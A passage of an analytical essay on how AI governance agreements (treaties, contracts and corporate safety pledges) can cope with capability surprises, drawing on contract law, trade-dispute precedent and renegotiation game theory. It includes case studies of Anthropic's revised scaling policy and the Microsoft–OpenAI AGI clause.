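Maggi and Staiger's results suggest that an AI tribunal should at first enforce only clear obligations. A vague clause could still be useful, because some jumps in capability would count as "substantial" on any reading. The parties could widen the tribunal's mandate as embedded evaluators or better tests improve its information. Maggi and Staiger found no case in which it was best to let the tribunal grant exceptions to a rigid rule. In their model, a firm ban that a judge can waive therefore does worse than a well-chosen alternative.

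Tribunals have an easier job in their model than they would under an AI agreement. In the model, the relevant facts can be verified, though describing them in the contract would take too much work, and the other side automatically obeys every ruling. Staiger notes that the WTO agreement fills 24,000 pages and is still far from a complete contract. An AI agreement would be at least as hard to write, and its tribunal would often be unable to verify the facts as well.

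### Five tools from contract law

Lawyers already have ways to bind parties to decisions made later. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (O'Keefe, 2019) surveys five of them for agreements signed before advanced AI arrives and meant to last afterward. O'Keefe's central advice is to postpone some binding decisions until the parties know more, and to limit those decisions with standards set at the start.

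The simplest tool is an option. In O'Keefe's example, a landowner offers to sell a plot for $5,000 at any time within thirty days, and takes $100 in return for not withdrawing the offer. A government could pay a developer now for the right to test its future models at a fixed fee. The holder can choose only whether to use the option, so the parties must be able to describe its content in advance. An option to reopen the agreement partly avoids this problem.

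Courts can also release a party when circumstances have changed drastically, under what O'Keefe calls impossibility doctrines. If a fire destroys a grain elevator, the builder hired to repair it no longer has to. Higher costs are usually not enough, so a shipowner who agreed to carry wheat to Iran is still bound when war closes the Suez Canal and lengthens the voyage from 10,000 to 13,000 miles.

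Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield, whose economic analysis O'Keefe draws on, would place the loss on the party better able to prevent the event or insure against it. If a model's abilities jumped unexpectedly, that party would usually be its developer, so a developer that asked to be excused from a commitment because its own model had improved too fast would have a weak case.

Contractual standards let the parties agree on a principle without listing the actions it requires. For example, the parties may promise their "best efforts" or suspend obligations during events beyond their control. American courts enforce such promises only if they can find a standard for judging performance. One court upheld a promise to market books with "due professional skill and competence" because publishing has recognisable standards. Another refused to enforce a promise between an author and a publisher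 to use their best efforts to agree on a renewal, because it had no objective criteria. A promise to use best efforts to contain a dangerous model would be easier to enforce if the contract referred to a published set of industry practices.

The parties can also promise to renegotiate when a named event occurs. An arbitral tribunal in a dispute between Kuwait and an oil company held that "an obligation to negotiate is not an obligation to agree", so such a promise needs a fallback. O'Keefe suggests making the party that would otherwise have the advantage pay heavily if the talks fail.

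O'Keefe's last tool is to send disputes to a third party. An expert can give a quick, binding answer to a technical question, and Microsoft and OpenAI later agreed to have an expert panel check a claim to have reached AGI. In arbitration, companies choose the rules and the arbitrators, and courts in many countries will enforce the award. Construction projects often use dispute boards, typically three neutral experts whom the parties appoint at the start.

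A dispute board seems particularly well suited to AI because its members follow the project before anything goes wrong. If such a board had been reading OpenAI's security logs from May 2026, it would not have had to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack from scratch in July. Expert and board decisions usually need a court judgment or arbitral award before anyone can enforce them, which two companies can obtain but two great powers mostly cannot. O'Keefe acknowledges that these tools typically were not designed for changes as radical as advanced AI.

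### Five years, then new conditions

Finke's proposal of July 2026 applies the same idea to a treaty that caps training compute. The cap holds for five years, and the signatories set up an organisation to work out when raising the cap would be safe. The organisation proposes the conditions, which must cover preparedness for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society.

The signatories must then agree to the conditions. If they can't, they may agree to extend the treaty by two years or end it. Any signatory can also withdraw because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

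Finke partly follows the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before committing to specific measures. Ozone depletion was slow enough for them to wait without binding limits on emissions. AI is developing faster, so Finke puts limits in place first and leaves how to relax them for later.

The older treaties in Finke's survey rely on dates and notice periods, and none states criteria for its own end. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty ran for 15 years, with a possible five-year extension. The Washington Naval Treaty let a signatory end it after a minimum term, on two years' notice and without giving a reason. Everyone can verify a date, but as Finke points out, a date bears little relation to whether the danger has passed. Developers who expect a treaty to lapse may also spend its final years preparing to train as fast as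 possible.

The most important control right in Finke's plan may be the right to withhold agreement. Because an extension needs agreement, a signatory that prefers no cap can refuse both the conditions and the extension, and the treaty ends. This gives the least cautious signatory the final decision. If the cap stayed in force until everyone agreed on new conditions, the most cautious signatory would decide instead. Finke requires agreement so that the organisation cannot impose conditions that are too lax or too strict, but suggests a variation in which the consent of a chosen group of signatories could be enough.

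The four-month notice period is based on how long data centres take to build. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so signatories that give notice when construction starts would be free to train by the time it is finished. But a rival that finds a better training method may not need a new building, and could overtake the signatories while they spend four months under the cap.

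### Fundamental change of circumstances

Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a country end or leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change and the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent. The change must also "radically" transform the obligations they still have to perform. A country cannot use the rule if it caused the change by breaking the treaty.

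Finke thinks one likely case that would meet these conditions is a country outside an AI treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members. But if the treaty has a clause about capability jumps, that clause is evidence that the parties foresaw such a jump. Better preparation for surprises therefore makes Article 62 harder to invoke.

The International Court of Justice reasoned in a similar way in 1997, in a dispute over dams that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed to build on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned the project, citing political change, the project's weaker economics and new environmental knowledge, among other reasons. The court held that the advances in environmental science were not completely unforeseen, and that some of the treaty's articles allowed the parties to adapt to them.

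Iceland had promised Britain that the International Court of Justice would settle disputes over any extension of its fishing limits, then argued that changed circumstances had ended the promise. In 1973 the court rejected that argument, holding that, whatever had happened to fishing, the duty to submit disputes to it had not radically changed. The ruling is encouraging for agreements about who decides, because a surprise may transform what a party loses by halting a training run but is less likely to transform its duty to submit a dispute about the halt to a tribunal.

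In 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld the European Community's suspension of trade concessions to Yugoslavia after war broke out there, so the 2004 statement O'Keefe quotes, that no country had ever successfully invoked the doctrine of changed circumstances in court, is slightly too strong. But the judges asked only whether the Community had made an obvious error in assessing the change, which largely left the Community to decide for itself whether the change justified suspension. That approach is unlikely to reassure the other party to an AI treaty.

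### Extraordinary events

Many arms-control treaties explicitly let a country that wants to leave judge for itself whether events justify leaving. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has an "extraordinary events" clause like the one in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A member that leaves must give notice and describe the events, but it doesn't have to convince anyone that they happened.

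North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reversed its decision before the notice ran out, and withdrew in 2003, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Finke reports that many other members do not recognise the withdrawal and that the United States considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under its withdrawal clause in 2002, and President George W. Bush said that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles.

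No tribunal ruled on whether either set of events was extraordinary. The clause lets a party withdraw without proving that a surprise occurred, so outsiders learn very little from a withdrawal about whether one did. A government that had secretly made a breakthrough in AI could cite a rival's progress and leave the agreement to exploit its own. Finke therefore rates such clauses low on accuracy and verifiability but high on preserving sovereignty, and would omit one if no country outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI.

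Drafters can still attach verifiable limits to the right to leave. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a withdrawing country must give twelve months' notice and remains bound while it is in an armed conflict. An AI treaty could similarly keep a country bound until inspectors had finished examining a reported incident. The country would still decide for itself whether events were extraordinary, but it could not cut the inquiry short by withdrawing.

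### Unforeseen developments

When a government restricts imports because of unexpected events, trade law requires it to explain to outsiders why they were unexpected. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows these restrictions temporarily if "unforeseen developments" and the government's trade commitments have led to a surge in imports that seriously injures its producers, or threatens to. If another government complains, a panel reviews the decision.

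An early trade dispute raised a problem similar to capability surprises. In 1950 the United States withdrew a tariff concession on women's felt hats after a change in fashion increased imports, and Czechoslovakia objected. The working party on the dispute agreed that everyone knows fashions change, but it accepted that American negotiators could not reasonably have foreseen how far this change would go or how much it would affect competition. A country could therefore treat the size of a change as unforeseen even if it had foreseen that kind of change.

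The test later became much harder to pass. The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, which took effect in 1995, did not repeat the phrase "unforeseen developments", and some governments thought they could ignore it. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in cases against South Korea and Argentina that the requirement still applied, and that a government must demonstrate such developments as a matter of fact. In 2001 the United States lost a case over lamb imports, partly because its investigators' report did not explain what had been unforeseen.

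American investigators justified the steel tariffs of 2002 by citing the Asian and Russian financial crises and the strength of the dollar and the American economy. Nobody doubted that the crises had happened, but a WTO panel and the Appellate Body found in 2003 that the investigators had not adequately shown how these events had increased imports of the particular steel products. A government can therefore prove that an event happened and still lose because it cannot connect the event to the harm.

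The test can be passed. In 2021 a panel rejected China's challenge to American safeguards on solar panels, including its claim about unforeseen developments, though China's appeal left the case unresolved. The losses may also make the test look harder than it is. Staiger reports that complainants won 82% of disputes under the GATT and 88% under the WTO, and shows that governments' choice of which cases to bring can produce such rates even if the judges are unbiased.

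Panels examine whether a government's published reasoning supports its claim, which is easier than working out what its negotiators once expected. The parties to an AI agreement could make the task easier still by recording their expectations in an annex when they sign. For example, they might forecast that no model's time horizon will exceed 100 hours within a year, under a named testing method. If a model then reaches 150 hours, a tribunal can verify that it has exceeded the forecast without deciding what anyone foresaw. The tribunal would still need a score it could trust, and each party would have a reason to skew the forecast so that later results would free it from its obligations.

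## Renegotiation after the surprise

The parties can change their terms whenever both agree, and a tribunal applies the terms as they stand on the day it rules. A term or punishment is renegotiation-proof if the parties would not jointly prefer to replace it when the time comes to apply it. Economists use this idea in two settings. In contract theory, a court can enforce the agreement, but the parties may agree to drop a clause before the court acts. In the theory of repeated games, there is no court, and the victim of a breach may prefer forgiving it to retaliating. Companies that contract under one country's law mostly face the first problem, and countries mostly face the second.

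### Clauses that both sides want to cancel

Suppose a leading country has promised its partner to halt training if capability jumps, and it would lose 4 by halting. If it keeps training, both countries must stop trading AI chips with each other for a year, and each would lose 6. The leader would halt if it expected the trade ban to be enforced, because 4 is less than 6. But once it has trained past the deadline, the ban can no longer prevent the breach, and both countries can avoid losing 6 by agreeing to lift it. A leader that expects this will break its promise and keep training.

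If the clause instead makes the leader pay 6 to its partner, the partner would lose 6 by waiving it. Waiving the clause creates no joint gain for the two to share, so it survives. Renegotiation therefore removes threats to waste value, such as the fines to third parties in the challenge mechanisms, but not payments between the parties. In the model in Watson's *Contract, Mechanism Design, and Technological Detail* (2001), the court can only move money between the parties, because they would rewrite any instruction to destroy money just before the court carried it out.

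Payments between the parties also have limits, which Hart and Moore derived in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988). Suppose again that a buyer and a seller have a contract that sets one price for trade (10 in this example) and another for no trade (0), and that a court cannot tell who refused to trade. The buyer is willing to trade at 10 if the good is worth at least 10 to him, and the seller is willing if it costs her no more than 10. If only one of them is willing, they can agree on a new price before the deadline. In Hart and Moore's model, the willing party then concedes just enough for the other to accept.

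| Value to buyer | Cost to seller | At a price of 10 | After renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | Both willing | Trade at 10 |
| 8 | 6 | Buyer refuses | Trade at 8 |
| 14 | 12 | Seller refuses | Trade at 12 |
| 8 | 12 | Both refuse | No trade |

The parties trade whenever trade is worthwhile, but both invest too little because they expect the new prices to give the gains from their investments to the other side. If the buyer had spent money to raise the good's value from 7 to 8, the price would also have risen from 7 to 8, and the seller would have received the whole gain. Similarly, a seller who cut her cost from 13 to 12 would have passed the saving on to the buyer.

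In an AI agreement, the leader might sell its partner a year's halt for 10. That price holds after a surprise only if it still lies between what the halt costs the leader and what it is worth to the partner. If a breakthrough raises the leader's cost from 6 to 12, the price rises to 12, even though the contract set it at 10.

### Acts that nobody can take back

Watson shows that the damage depends on when the parties can renegotiate and on who takes the final action. In his example, an advertising agency prepares a campaign for a masonry company to use at a trade show, and no court can check whether the agency makes an effort. If the agency does, the campaign is worth 5 to the company and 3 to the agency, because it will help the agency attract other clients. If the agency doesn't, the campaign is worth nothing to either.

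Suppose the company pays 4.9 if it uses the campaign at the show and nothing otherwise. It will use a good campaign, because that leaves it 0.1 better off, so a threat to refuse is not credible. The agency gets 3 + 4.9 = 7.9 from a good campaign and nothing from a bad one, so it will make an effort that costs 6.

Now suppose the company must tell the court its choice a week before the show, and the court then enforces that choice. The company can say no to a good campaign and owe nothing. The two would then lose a joint gain of 8 unless they renegotiate. If they renegotiate and split the gain equally, each gets 4. The company prefers 4 to 0.1, so it says no. The agency foresees that it will get only 4 and does not make the effort.

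A contract can withstand renegotiation better if payment depends on an irreversible act rather than an earlier announcement. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is irreversible because nobody can recall them once others have copied them. A developer could promise to pay a partner a large sum if the developer publishes the weights. A training halt is harder to protect, because the developer decides every day whether to continue the halt, and the parties can renegotiate just as often.

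### A punishment that the victim wants to carry out

The same difficulty affects retaliation between countries. Suppose two countries each get 10 a year if both keep a limit on training and 2 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that country gets 12 and the other gets 0.

Suppose they agree, as in the earlier example of retaliation, that any breach ends the limit for good. With these payoffs, the threat would deter a country whose discount factor is at least 0.2. But after a breach, both countries would get 2 a year under the punishment and 10 a year if they restored the limit, so both would agree to restore it. A country that expects this gets 12 in the year of the breach and 10 a year afterwards, so the threat doesn't deter it.

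Suppose that after a breach, the offender must keep to the limit for a year while the victim trains freely, and then both return to the agreement.

| | Offender | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the breach | 12 | 0 |
| Year of punishment | 0 | 12 |
| Every later year | 10 | 10 |

The victim gets 12 in the year of punishment and would get only 10 by forgiving, so it refuses to cancel the punishment. The offender gains 2 from the breach and loses 10 a year later, so the punishment deters a breach if 10δ is at least 2. The minimum discount factor is again 0.2.

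The offender must also be willing to accept its punishment. If it breaks the limit again in the punishment year, it gets 2 instead of 0, but must then serve the punishment the following year and get 0 instead of 10. This is the same comparison of 2 now with 10 a year later, so a discount factor of 0.2 is again enough.

Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin set out the general test in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). A plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if, of any two courses of events it prescribes, neither is better for both players. A plan that threatens endless mutual defection fails because it also prescribes cooperation, which both players prefer. The plan with a single year of punishment passes because the victim prefers that punishment to cooperation.

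If the countries can pay each other, they may still soften the punishment. Together they get 12 in the year of punishment but would get 20 if both kept the limit. Suppose they keep the limit and the offender pays the victim enough to split the extra 8 equally. The victim then gets 16 and the offender 4. The offender loses 6 instead of 10, so the minimum discount factor rises to one third.

A capability surprise can make a punishment of fixed length too short to deter a breach. If a breakthrough raises the gain from unilaterally breaking the limit from 2 to 8, one year of punishment (without side payments) is enough only if the discount factor is at least 0.8. Two years would lower the minimum to about 0.52. The parties should therefore let the length of the punishment vary with the gain from the breach, although they may not be able to prove the size of that gain.

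The victim's payoff of 12 is the weak point when the agreement concerns dangerous AI. If the victim believes that a year of training without limits risks a catastrophe, that year may be worth only 9 to it, and it would then rather forgive. To make a threat of retaliation credible, a country needs a punishment that it would gain from carrying out, such as taking over part of the offender's chip quota or collecting a deposit.

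### When there are many victims

In *A Theory of Full International Cooperation* (1999), Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, applied this kind of test to agreements among many countries. He found that full cooperation can pass it only if there are not too many countries, because punishing one free-rider means giving up the benefits of everyone else's restraint.

Suppose a country loses 5 by restraining itself, and every signatory, including that country, gains 2. With three signatories, each gets 3 × 2 − 5 = 1 when all comply. If one cheats, the other two can stop restraining themselves for a year while the cheater makes amends by restraining itself. Each of the two then gets 2, which is more than 1, so they carry out the punishment.

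With ten signatories, each gets 15 when all comply. If one cheated and the other nine punished it, the nine would get only 2 each, so they would forgive it instead. The ten could instead appoint two members to punish any cheat. Those two would get 16 each, more than the 15 from full compliance, and the offender would get 11. But cheating gains a country 3 and this punishment lowers its payoff by only 4, so the discount factor must be at least 0.75 to deter cheating.

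Limits on dangerous training are like limits on emissions in that everyone benefits from each country's restraint. If a large coalition's only threat is to resume training, most members probably won't want to carry it out. The coalition may do better to name a few enforcers in advance, or to rely on trade measures that benefit whoever imposes them.

### Who gains from a new bargain

The surprise can change how much each party gets from keeping the agreement, as well as the temptation to break it. Suppose cooperation between a leader and a follower creates a surplus of 10, and neither has anything to fall back on. If they bargain with equal strength, they get 5 each. Now suppose a breakthrough means the leader could get 6 without the agreement, which is called its outside option. Cooperation adds only 4 to that. If they split the 4 equally, the leader gets 6 + 2 = 8 and the follower gets 2.

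The follower may have to spend something first, such as 4 to rebuild its data centres for inspectors. If it expected an equal split, it would spend the 4 to receive 5, for a net gain of 1. If it thinks the breakthrough has even odds, it expects to receive only (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5, which is less than 4, so it refuses. The leader also loses, because it expects 3 without an agreement and would have expected 6.5 with one.

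Paying for the verifiable investment solves this, as in the earlier hold-up example. If the leader pays the follower 1 towards the rebuilding, the follower expects 0.5 and the leader 5.5, so both gain. Signing early also helps, because the agreement becomes harder to reach once everyone can see who is ahead. Before then, if each country is equally likely to make the breakthrough, each expects 5 and will pay the 4.

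The result also depends on how people bargain. Some theorists argue that an outside option matters only if a party would use it. The leader would then get 6, just enough to keep it from leaving, and the follower 4. The follower would expect 4.5 and sign. In *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton found that bargains struck in the laboratory fitted this theory better than splitting the difference. We don't know whether governments would behave the same way after a breakthrough.

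Political scientists have used a similar argument to explain wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why countries fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses. One of his answers is that a country growing stronger cannot commit to not exploiting its strength later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of destructive conflict to large, rapid shifts in power.

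Suppose two countries share something worth 10 a year for three years. A war now would cost each of them 2 and give the winner all 30. With even odds, each expects 15 − 2 = 13 from fighting. But if the follower waits a year, the leader will be strong enough to take everything from then on. Even if the leader hands over the whole 10 this year, the follower gets only 10 in total, which is less than 13, so it fights. Both would have preferred to share equally for three years and get 15 each.

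A follower in AI might sabotage data centres instead of going to war, but the reasoning is the same. It holds only if the follower is fairly sure that waiting would be ruinous. If the follower sees a 30% chance that the lead will fade and that the final two years' gains will be shared equally, waiting is worth up to 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13, as much as fighting. Above 30%, the leader can offer a deal that the follower prefers to fighting. Leads in AI may well be short, which makes this less alarming, unless the follower believes that the next breakthrough will be decisive.

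### The case for letting the parties renegotiate

A contract that nobody could renegotiate would also have drawbacks. In the earlier example of a halt triggered by a proxy, renegotiation that cancelled every needless halt would cut the expected cost from 0.58 to 0.40.

In *Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation* (2015), Maggi and Staiger examine how to design an agreement that governments can renegotiate once they know how much free trade would benefit them. In the model, compensation between governments is wasteful because they seldom pay each other in cash. They are more likely to offer changes in tariffs, which may hurt the government making them more than they help the other.

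Such waste limits what renegotiation can fix. In the earlier example, when control passed to the partner, the leader could pay the partner to lift a needless halt, because training was worth 2 to the leader and the partner lost only 1 from it. If more than half of every payment is lost before it reaches the partner, no payment the leader is willing to make would compensate the partner, and the needless halt continues.

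The starting terms therefore matter. Maggi and Staiger compare two rules. A property rule gives one side a right that it can lose only by agreeing to give it up, such as a partner's right to insist on a halt. A liability rule lets a party act without permission if it pays damages fixed in advance. They find that high uncertainty about the benefits favours liability rules and low uncertainty favours property rules. Capability surprises are highly uncertain, which is a reason to fix damages when signing rather than rely on a deal afterwards. Negotiating afterwards also takes time that the parties may need to respond.

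The discussion so far covers only the parties' own gains and losses. Two AI companies might willingly cancel a halt that was protecting everyone else. If outsiders bear much of the risk, the agreement could require the parties to get consent from someone who represents those outsiders, such as a regulator, before changing the terms.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

At least two parties must agree to change a contract, but a company can change a public promise alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety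 procedures.

Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. They do not need the consent of any rival, customer or government.

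Anthropic's main reason for changing the terms is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others train without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this situation, which would have tested the original terms, has not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) adds that it found its thresholds far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Even the developer could not tell whether its model had crossed the threshold, which is worse than the usual case in which only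 the developer knows.

Anthropic also says that governments have acted slowly and that a single company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest of its security levels for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 warning covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and that the second version broadened it to any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic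 would then have had to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the United States government.

Many people nevertheless thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued over what the company had promised. One quoted a promise in an earlier essay to delay AI development "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read that as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

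Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, goes further in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the company is basically giving up on hard commitments and will instead rely on arguments that seem reasonable to itself. Williams and Freund also worry that Anthropic has lost a way to signal that it takes the danger seriously. A pause would have shown this because it would have been expensive, whereas publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable and going ahead anyway will not have the same effect. They also fear that some of the eleven other companies with similar policies will weaken theirs.

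They came to view the change more favourably than they had at first. They reason that Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had kept the pledge and obeyed it. If it had used the exception instead, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the risk even when they added a lot. The old policy also discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. They prefer a company that is open about what it won't do, though they note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

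They argue persuasively about honesty, but they also concede that the pledge could not serve the purpose of a commitment. Anthropic kept the safeguards it had already introduced, which it says it could sustain, and withdrew the promise that might have become an enormous burden. This is what one would expect of a self-enforcing promise. Nobody outside the company could collect anything if it broke its word, so nobody had a reason to refuse the change, and only the risk to its reputation discouraged it.

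Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. First, it will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, it will delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. These conditions address the fear of falling behind, but they depend on facts about rivals that are usually private, and Anthropic admits it often won't have enough information to tell whether they apply. A surprise advance by a rival could release Anthropic from the first promise, and Anthropic alone would judge whether it had done so.

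The company has since revised the policy four more times. In April it made explicit that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a clarification. By July it had twice rewritten the threshold for automated research. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model does not cross that threshold if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The company reasons that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revisions may all be sensible, but a partner whose obligations depended on that threshold would have wanted a say in them, as Microsoft and OpenAI each had when they amended the contract that tied their rights to AGI.

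## A contract that turned on AI capability: Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2026

From 2019 to 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI, which outsiders could not easily determine. If press reports about 2023 are right, the two companies revised that condition three times, and each version used a different method to decide whether it had been met.

| Agreement | What decided whether AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose |
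|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's board | Rights to the AGI system |
| 2023 (reported) | The ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Rights to the AGI system |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's declaration, checked by an expert panel | Exclusive rights, a share of revenue and access to research methods |
| April 2026 | Nothing; payments and licence end on fixed dates | Nothing in the published terms |

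### A decision for OpenAI's board

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The licence did not cover AGI. By OpenAI's own account, quoted in VentureBeat, the six directors of its nonprofit board would decide whether it had reached AGI.

OpenAI held this control right, knew the models best, and stood to gain from a declaration. It could then have kept the new system to itself or offered it to Microsoft's competitors. Jin (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* that the contract also barred Microsoft from developing AGI on its own until 2030. Microsoft therefore had nothing to gain from a declaration, which could have left it with neither OpenAI's best system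 nor permission to build a rival.

The contract defined AGI, but the public did not see the wording until May 2026, when the 36-page agreement became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) gives the definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2019 announcement had instead described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. A model that had mastered mathematics, physics and chemistry might fit the 2019 description but fail the contract's test, because most paid work is in other fields.

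The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that the contract's test is also hard to apply. The economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and it may be impossible to tell whether a system outperforms people at them until employers use it. Laws or ethical worries could delay their doing so for years.

Some Microsoft executives thought at the time that the clause was arbitrary and unenforceable. According to Jin, chief executive Satya Nadella accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI. Court filings that GeekWire examined fit this account. Microsoft's chief technology officer had written that he "got very, very worried" when he compared the company's model training with Google's, and its finance chief expected most of the financial return to come from selling cloud computing to OpenAI. The event in the clause seemed remote, so accepting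 it was probably a small concession for a chance to catch up in AI and earn cloud revenue.

The board's right was also weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023 the directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft. Over the weekend Microsoft prepared a subsidiary to hire him and his colleagues, at an estimated cost of $25 billion. Its executives then vetted candidates for a new board, and Altman returned within days. Directors who declared AGI against Microsoft's wishes could have expected a similar response. The threat of losing the staff might have deterred a true declaration as much as a false one.

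### A profit test

In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported on an undisclosed 2023 agreement that set out when OpenAI would have achieved AGI. According to a summary of the report quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), this would happen only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Documents that OpenAI gave investors put that total at about $100 billion.

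The $100 billion figure is an odd proxy for intelligence. A company could earn that much over many years from a modest product, or build an extraordinary system and never sell it. The test makes more sense as protection for investors. OpenAI capped what its early backers could earn, and under this definition Microsoft would lose its rights only once the technology could generate enough to pay those backers in full.

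OpenAI still stood to gain from declaring AGI, but it first needed a very profitable technology. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concludes that the clause favoured Microsoft and that the partnership would last "basically forever", since OpenAI had never made a profit and expected revenue of about $4 billion in 2024. That conclusion was too confident, because OpenAI's revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, by GeekWire's figures. Revenue is not profit, but growth this fast can quickly bring a dollar threshold within reach.

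The reported wording also refers to the ability to generate profits, which is harder to verify than profits already earned, which an accountant can check. Whether a new system could earn $100 billion depends on prices, competitors and the cost of running it, so two honest forecasters could disagree about that as easily as about whether it is AGI.

It is also unclear whether the profit test took the decision away from the board. In July 2024 Fortune (2024) still quoted OpenAI's description of its structure, in which "the board determines when we've attained AGI". Microsoft evidently still saw the clause as a risk, as Jin reported in June 2025 that the company wanted either to remove it or to secure exclusive access to OpenAI's technology after AGI.

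### An expert panel

Microsoft got much of what it wanted in October 2025, when OpenAI needed its consent to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it a veto over such changes. According to GeekWire, a financing round led by the Japanese investment group SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year. Delay would therefore have been expensive for OpenAI.

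Under the new agreement, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) published the main terms in a joint statement with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also pursue AGI itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models would face limits on compute, set well above the size of the leading systems at the time.

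The agreement therefore combined a third party's finding with a date and a compute proxy. The date limited how much the panel's ruling could affect Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods. If the panel wrongly verified AGI in 2028, Microsoft would lose two years of access, and if it wrongly refused, OpenAI would have to share its methods for at most two more years.

The revenue share had no such limit, so OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the rate at 20%, which on revenue of $20 billion comes to $4 billion a year. Maggi and Staiger's rule for when a tribunal deters a bad claim suggests that the panel would have struggled to deter a premature one. Even a 1% chance of the panel wrongly accepting the claim would be worth $40 million to OpenAI for each year of payments it avoided, probably more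 than the cost of presenting the case. The damage to OpenAI's reputation from a rejected claim might have been a stronger deterrent.

Microsoft would have lost those payments and its exclusive rights, so both companies had a large stake in who sat on the panel. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* notes that it was unclear who would choose the experts. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* adds that it was also unclear how they would decide. It also says AGI had become a formal, technical milestone, but the companies' statement contains no technical test.

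Without a published test, it is hard to tell even what kind of expert the panel needed. Labour economists could help judge whether a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, while accountants would be better suited to a test based on $100 billion in profits. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft published another joint statement. In it, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it remained the same, but they did not say what the definition was.

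### Fixed dates

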